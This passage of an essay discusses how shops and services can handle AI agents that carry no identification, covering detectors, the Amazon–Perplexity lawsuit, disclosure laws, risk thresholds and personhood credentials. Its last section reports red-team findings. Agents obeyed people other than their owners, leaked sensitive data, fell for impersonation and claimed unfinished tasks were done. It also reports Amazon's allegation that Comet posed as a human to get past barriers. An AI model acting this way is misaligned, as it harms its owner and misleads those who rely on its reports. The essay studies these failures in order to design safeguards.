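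But the browser details used in training and testing came from the same devices. When *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) used the same data but tested its detector on devices left out of training, the score fell from 0.980 to 0.618, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A real shop's visitors often use unfamiliar devices, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how such a detector would perform there.

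New agents are also a problem. Wang and colleagues' classifier can't name an agent it wasn't trained on, though they think some differences between agents and people may also hold for new agents. Kang and colleagues did not test new agents or new versions of old ones. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months, so a shop would have to keep collecting examples and retraining its detector.

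### How a small error rate blocks many people

Suppose the camera shop gets 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 by undeclared agents and 99,000 by people. Its detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. If the shop blocks everyone the detector flags, it blocks 990 agents and 990 people, so half of those it blocks are people even though the detector is right 99% of the time.

Agents are a minority on most sites. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare estimate that AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. That figure includes crawlers that collect training data. HUMAN estimates that these crawlers still make up about two thirds of AI traffic, so the share from agents that shop or fill in forms must be much smaller.

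The shop would need a detector that wrongly flagged only about one person in 10,000 for people to make up just 1% of the visitors it blocks. The published tests can't establish a rate close to that. Kang and colleagues had no false alarms among 30 people, but a detector that wrongly flagged 9.5% of people would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 30. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 human visits without a false alarm.

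A detector's mistakes probably wouldn't fall evenly across users. Someone who uses a screen reader or can't use a mouse may behave quite unlike the students in a university study, so the same disabled customer could be blocked on every visit while most other people never noticed the detector.

Detection also takes away some of people's privacy, because the shop has to examine every visitor to find the few agents. Kang and colleagues cite research on more than 150,000 people by Crichton and colleagues, which found that users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. A signature requires nothing from human visitors, which is a good reason to prefer it where agents are willing to sign.

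### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet had accessed protected systems without authorisation and that Perplexity had disguised it as a human user to get past technical barriers. Amazon brought the claims under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

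Amazon said publicly that outside apps that shop for customers should operate openly and respect a store's decision not to deal with them. It pointed out that restaurants know when a delivery app is placing an order. The practical case for openness is good, because a shop can't apply its safeguards for agents if it doesn't know one is present. Ana can give an agent permission to use her account, but that doesn't obviously give her the right to decide what the shop may know about the agent.

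Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user has the user's permissions. On this view, a customer who may log in, compare prices and buy a camera may use software to help, without telling the shop which software. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued in its appeal that Comet acted no differently from a person visiting the site with a browser. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling. That worry is reasonable, because Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, and a store that can recognise its rivals' agents can block them.

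On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Comet from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case continued. The injunction was on hold by early April, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win under either law because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

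The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon sought another hearing, but the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Comet can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users, but no court has reached a final judgment on Amazon's claims.

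The ruling is a substantial but narrow win for the view that a user's agent has the user's rights. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. An agent that logged in from its developer's data centre instead of the customer's computer might get a different result. The court also interpreted anti-hacking laws, which don't settle whether a shop's terms of use may require disclosure or whether the shop may try to block agents technically.

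The court's caution about anti-hacking law seems right, because criminal penalties are a harsh way to enforce a shop's preferences about software. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* says the institute and two civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. A narrower disclosure rule could still be sensible, particularly if it stopped large shops from using the disclosures to exclude competitors.

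### Whether the law requires disclosure

Existing disclosure laws mainly stop people from mistaking software for a human. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If Ana's agent emailed an employee of the shop to negotiate a discount, Fernhill would probably have to make sure the employee knew the sender was an AI. The duty wouldn't apply if the agent sent an order straight to the shop's software, because no person would receive it. The Index's counts predate this duty, so disclosure to people may be more common now.

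In the United States, the rules depend on the state. Maine requires a business to tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if they could reasonably mistake it for a human. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its use of AI when a customer clearly asks, and requires members of regulated professions to disclose it upfront in some high-risk conversations. These duties protect consumers from businesses, so the shop might have to tell Ana that its sales assistant is an AI, but Ana's agent wouldn't have to tell the shop that it is an AI too. New York and California also have disclosure rules for companion chatbots, but those rules don't cover shopping agents.

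California's older bot law, in force since 2019, comes closer to covering agents that deal with businesses. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity if the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote by deceiving them about the content of a message. The law defines "person" to include companies, so a shop could in principle be the victim. But an agent that places an honest order doesn't deceive the shop about the order's content. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account, which may not describe Ana's ordinary account if an agent uses it once a month.

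If Ana's agent and the shop's sales agent agreed a price between themselves, none of these laws would clearly require either side to disclose that it was using an AI. The shop could still make disclosure a condition of sale, which would give Ana's agent a contractual duty to identify itself. But if the agent used her browser and ignored the condition, the shop might never find out.

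## How to treat a party that carries no identification

The law won't make every agent declare itself, and detectors make mistakes, so the camera shop will keep getting orders from callers it can't identify. It can refuse these callers, serve them but give them less authority, look for other evidence, or limit what all callers can do, identified or not. The best choice depends mainly on what the caller asks for.

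### When refusing makes sense

Suppose the shop gains V by serving an honest caller and loses L by serving a malicious one, and P is the chance that an untagged caller is malicious. Refusing gains nothing. Serving therefore pays on average as long as (1 − P) × V is greater than P × L, which means the shop should refuse when:

P > V / (V + L)

If a fraud costs ten times as much as an honest order earns, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. In the earlier examples, an untagged caller had a 2.8% chance of being malicious when few honest callers carried tags, and a 17% chance when most did. The shop should therefore accept untagged callers in the first case and refuse them in the second. If a fraud costs only as much as an honest order earns, the threshold is 50% and the shop should accept them in both cases.

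The same caller can therefore deserve different answers to different requests. The amounts in this table are invented, except those for the camera order, which are the shop's figures from earlier.

| Request | Gain if honest | Loss if malicious | Refuse above | At 2.8% risk | At 17% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up prices | €0.50 | €0.05 | 91% | Serve | Serve |
| Reserve a camera for a day | €10 | €10 | 50% | Serve | Serve |
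| Buy a €900 camera | €90 | €830 | 9.8% | Serve | Refuse |
| Change an account's delivery address | €5 | €900 | 0.6% | Refuse | Refuse |

The rule has two weaknesses. The shop has to estimate P, which changes as attackers get tags, and V covers only what the shop gains. If a benefits office turns away a genuine claimant, the office loses nothing, but the claimant may miss a rent payment. A public service should count that harm in V, which raises the threshold and makes refusal harder to justify.

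### What the alternatives are worth

Suppose the shop gets 100 untagged orders for the €900 camera, and 17 are fraudulent. The table compares the policies using invented but plausible success rates.

| Policy | What the shop does | Assumed effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Ships everything | All 17 frauds succeed | −€6,600 |
| Refuse | Turns everyone away | No sales and no fraud | €0 |
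| Reduced authority | Accepts reservations only, with payment at the counter | Half the honest customers come, and no fraudsters | +€3,700 |
| Other evidence | Asks for a code that the bank sends to the cardholder's phone | 95% of honest customers and 10% of fraudsters pass | +€5,700 |
| Limit on the action | Holds each order for a day and alerts the cardholder | The shop stops 70% of frauds, at €20 each, but loses 5% of honest sales | +€2,600 |

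The order of the last three could easily change with other success rates, and a shop without a counter can't use the reservation policy at all. But refusing everyone is a poor choice whenever the shop has a decent alternative, and makes most sense when the shop can't get other evidence or undo the harm.

A spending cap alone helps less than it seems to, because it reduces the gain and the loss in roughly the same proportion. If untagged callers could buy only goods worth up to €90, the shop might gain €9 on an honest order and lose €101 on a fraudulent one. The threshold would be 8%, slightly lower than before, and the shop would still lose about €970 on the 100 orders. Holding the parcel for a day works better because it reduces the loss much more than the gain. The average fraud then costs €263 instead of €830, and the threshold rises to about 25%.

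Limiting the action for everyone becomes more worthwhile as attackers obtain tags, which is also when refusing untagged callers stops working. In an earlier example, 100 of 8,920 tagged callers were malicious. If each tagged caller placed one order, holding all those orders for a day would prevent about €56,700 of fraud and lose about €39,700 in honest sales. If no attacker had a tag, the shop would lose those sales without preventing any fraud.

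### Whether suspicion makes everyone identify themselves

A supporter of refusal could reply that suspicion is useful because it pushes honest callers to identify themselves. Grossman (1981) gives a precise economic version of this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. A sensible buyer assumes that a silent seller's box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three". The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

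Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman reveals everything.

Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 show their grades, the others average 2.9, so every student above 2.9 gains by showing theirs. The remaining students then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too, and so on until no student gains by hiding a grade.

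*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to AI agents. If trustworthy people verify their agents, others may suspect that the owners of unverified agents have something to hide. If unravelling worked fully, governments wouldn't need to make agents carry identification. Grossman similarly considered what a law requiring disclosure adds to a law against lying.

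But unravelling requires proof to be free, and the buyer must know that the seller has it. Suppose an operator could be worth anything from €0 to €100 to the shop, with every value equally likely, and proving its worth costs €10. The operator will pay for proof only if its worth is at least €10 more than the shop assumes about silent operators. If T is the worth at which proof just pays, silent operators are worth T/2 on average, so:

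T − 10 = T/2

Operators worth less than €20 stay silent. The shop values them at €10 on average, and none of them would gain by paying for proof. If proof cost €50 or more, nobody would buy it.

Unravelling also fails when some people can't get proof at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about facts their company could safely reveal. One answer, as Smith explains, is that some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

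Suppose a tenth of operators can't get proof, whatever their worth, and the rest can get it free. The silent group then contains the operators without proof, worth €50 on average, and those who have proof but are worth less than T. Silence and proof are equally good for an operator worth exactly T, so T has to equal the group's average:

T = (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × T/100 × T/2) / (0.1 + 0.9 × T/100)

This gives a T of €24. Nearly a quarter of the operators who could prove their worth choose not to. The shop values every silent operator at €24, although those without proof are worth €50 on average. Even if only 1% of operators lacked proof, 9% of the others would stay silent too.

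*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats these failures as versions of the same problem, in which only the sender knows what disclosure would cost. That fits the camera shop well, because it can't tell whether a caller that shows no identification has something to hide, can't afford a credential or has no way to get one.

Buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. As expected, people disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. But many of the people on the other side weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A person who deals with an unfamiliar agent twice a year doesn't get the feedback that a shop gets from seeing its fraud losses every month.

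### Honest callers without proof

The main problem for small developers is the cost of being vetted. Suppose an issuer charges €500 a year to vet an operator. If Fernhill's agents place a million orders a year, the fee adds a twentieth of a cent to each. A student whose home-made agent places 50 orders a year would pay €10 an order, so the student will probably stay untagged even if the agent is honest. A free, automatically issued key would help, because the shop could accept a few small orders signed with it and relax its limits as the key's record grows.

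Some people can't get proof of identity. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If a refugee has no passport, a shop gains nothing by insisting on one, but it could accept payment that it can confirm before dispatch, such as a bank transfer or cash at the counter. A public service has a stronger duty to these people than a shop does, so it should also keep a telephone line or an office where staff can consider other evidence.

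A detector can mistake people who use assistive software for agents, though they may have no agent to identify. A credential for the software would be a bad solution because it could reveal the user's disability to every site. Refusing these users may be unlawful, because the European Accessibility Act has required most online shops that serve EU consumers to be accessible since June 2025. A shop that needs another check should offer one that doesn't depend on seeing a picture or moving a mouse.

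In all these cases, more suspicion penalises honest people without producing more proof. Holding every expensive order for a day treats people without identification the same as everyone else.

### Identifying the person instead

Adler and colleagues propose giving people personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a tax office, gives each person at most one. Applicants provide evidence from the offline world, such as by showing a passport or appearing in person, so that an AI can't simply apply for thousands.

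When Ana uses her credential at the camera shop, her phone sends a mathematical proof that she holds a valid one, along with a pseudonym she uses only there. Even if the shop, the pharmacy and the issuer combine their records, they can't use the credential to link her visits.

Personhood credentials would help with the reseller who registered 500 agents to buy 500 discounted cameras. If the shop allowed one camera per credential, the reseller would get one, no matter how many agents placed orders. Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers, so that no single organisation controls who counts as a person. If the shop accepted four issuers, one person could buy up to four cameras, which is a tolerable limit.

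Ana could also use her credential to vouch for her agent. The shop would learn that a real person had vouched for the agent, but not her name. If the agent caused trouble and she did nothing about it, the shop could bar her pseudonym, and she couldn't return under a new one with the same credential.

The credential doesn't show that a person is using the account, since Ana can verify an account and then hand it to an agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for money and pass them to bots, if services don't limit how often each credential can be used. Lending can be profitable even with a limit. If the reseller makes €60 on each camera and pays 500 people €20 each to buy one camera with their credentials, the reseller still earns €20,000. The credential also doesn't identify anyone a fraud victim could sue.

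Personhood credentials could create a new group of untagged people. A system that relied on government documents would exclude many people who lack them, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. Issuers could use other evidence, such as the pattern of a person's iris, as in a system described in a later paper on the design of these credentials, *Personhood Credentials* (2025). Many people may not want to share that, though. Adler and colleagues also warn that readers may discount what people without credentials write. They suggest that services will exclude fewer people if they require credentials only for optional extras.

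They seem best suited to things a service wants to ration, such as free trials, votes and discounted cameras. They are much less useful for approving a €900 payment, because the shop needs to know whether the cardholder agreed.

### A response that depends on what the other side carries

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that warned the airliner's crew before the Washington collision, doesn't need every aircraft to carry the same equipment. It sends radio queries, measures how long each reply takes to arrive and calculates the distance. What TCAS II, the version on large airliners, can do next depends on the other aircraft. The table's last column gives a roughly comparable caller at the camera shop.

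| What the other aircraft carries | What TCAS II can do | Comparable caller |
|---|---|---|
| No working transponder | Nothing | An agent that looks just like its user |
| A transponder that doesn't report altitude | Warn the pilots of nearby traffic | An undeclared program that the shop has detected |
| A transponder that reports altitude | Also tell its own pilots to climb or descend | An agent with a known operator |
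| TCAS II | Also coordinate, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends | An agent with a known operator and a signed permission |

A good way to introduce a signal is to make it useful before everyone has adopted it. The first airline to install TCAS II got protection from every aircraft with an ordinary altitude-reporting transponder, without waiting for other airlines to buy the system. A shop could similarly give each caller as much authority as the caller's evidence supports, while staying open to the public.

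TCAS can't detect a glider without a transponder, so pilots still have to look out the window. Coordination also depends on both crews following TCAS's instructions. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS told the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but an air traffic controller had already told the airliner to descend, and its crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. This happened even though both had the best equipment in the table, so a shop should likewise keep some limits on orders that arrive with complete credentials.

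### A distance that is safe without signals

A self-driving car could avoid relying on signals by keeping far enough away from other cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules aim to ensure that the car never causes a crash. They don't guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety into concrete conditions that engineers can check, with a mathematical proof that following them prevents collisions.

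The simplest rule covers one car following another. The rear car must be able to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and even if the rear car speeds up before it reacts and then brakes fairly gently. The smallest safe distance is:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it applies afterwards, and B is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

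Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes one second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car might brake at 8 m/s².

1. In the response second, the rear car travels 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s.
2. It needs another 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 81.5 metres.
3. The front car stops in 25 metres.
4. The rear car therefore has to start at least 56.5 metres behind.

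Suppose the front car signals that it can't brake harder than 6 m/s². If that is true, the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, and a gap of 48.2 metres is enough. With cars 4.5 metres long, the shorter gap would let the lane carry about 16% more traffic. But if the signal is false and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap is 8.3 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 29 km/h.

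The proof covers one dangerous moment at a time. As long as the gap is safe, the rear car can drive normally. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to brake within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees enough room for this, so the car is also safe at the start of the next dangerous moment.

The guarantee works without signals, but it assumes a limit on how hard other cars can brake. A front car that brakes at 9 m/s² exceeds that limit, so the proof no longer applies. The rear car could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but would then have to stay 81.5 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such extreme assumptions would stop traffic from flowing normally, and that regulators should set reasonable values.

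The formula also shows which unverified signals are fairly safe to use. If the front car signals that it can brake at 9 m/s², the rear car should increase the gap to 59.3 metres. If the signal is false, the gap is less than three metres longer than it needed to be. So a car can act on an unverified signal that makes it more careful, but should require strong proof before acting on one that makes it less careful. Similarly, the shop has good reason to pause Ana's order if it gets an unsigned message that her card has been stolen, but not to ship the order to a new address because of an unsigned message that she approved it. Attackers could still use false warnings to delay orders, so the shop needs a quick way to check them.

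### Limits on what any agent can do

The shop can keep the equivalent of a safe distance by limiting how much it can lose before it discovers a problem. Loosemore's spending caps, confirmations, receipts and ways to undo an action can all help keep that loss small, depending on the details of how they work.

A cap on the shop's total risk is more useful than a cap on each order. If the shop ships at most ten unconfirmed orders a day, it can lose no more than €8,300 a day to fraudulent camera orders, even if every caller is malicious. Like the 56.5-metre gap, this limit does not depend on estimating who is dangerous.

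Confirmation has to reach Ana through a channel that her agent doesn't control. If the shop emails her a confirmation link and the agent reads her email, a hijacked agent can click it. A fingerprint check on her phone is much better. The receipt should go to contact details the shop already had, because a hijacker could have supplied any new ones in the order.

In general, an action that is harder to reverse needs a stricter check beforehand. A service can stop a parcel that hasn't left the warehouse, but it can't take back a medical record that an agent has sent to a stranger, so it needs confirmation before it releases one.

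Loosemore's flowchart for handling agents begins with a stricter rule: "No signature, no entry." This is reasonable for a channel built for agents, but an agent in Ana's browser will use the ordinary checkout. Loosemore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human took the action. The shop therefore has to put its caps and confirmations on the ordinary checkout too, where they will sometimes annoy people doing their own shopping.

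These limits suit shopping better than some public services. Loosemore doesn't know whether the approach emerging for payments will work for benefits, health or housing. A service can also struggle with requests that are all legitimate. Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. A spending cap or a confirmation wouldn't help if each objection came from a real homeowner with a right to object. The municipality would need more staff or a faster way to decide cases.

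### When an AI agent has to judge the caller

The shop may leave some of these decisions to its own sales agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with people who have no authority over them. Their six agents could use email, chat and file storage, and run commands on their own virtual computers. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also send it messages. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to confuse, mislead or break the agents.

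The researchers describe eleven cases that went wrong. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners and disclosed sensitive information, and in one case somebody posed as an agent's owner. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to help fake an email, and another rejected an attempt at manipulation.

The cases show that these failures can happen but not how often, since the researchers were looking for failures and gave the agents very few restrictions. Newer models may also do better. Still, some of the weaknesses need a fix outside the model. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. A name in a chat window is no better evidence of identity than the "From" line of an unauthenticated email, and ordinary software can check the account behind it before the agent sees the message. In several cases, agents also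 reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. A customer's receipt should therefore come from the system that carried out the order, not from the agent's account.

An agent may also treat callers differently because of a label that nobody has checked. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. The models contributed different amounts depending on whether they were told they were playing against themselves or another AI agent. If a sales agent reacted to labels this way, a dishonest caller could try several labels and keep the one that got the best price.

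Neither study compared how an agent treats the same request with and without a valid credential, so the evidence on this is limited. For now, the shop would be wise to have ordinary software check credentials and enforce order limits, and leave the sales agent to answer questions about cameras.
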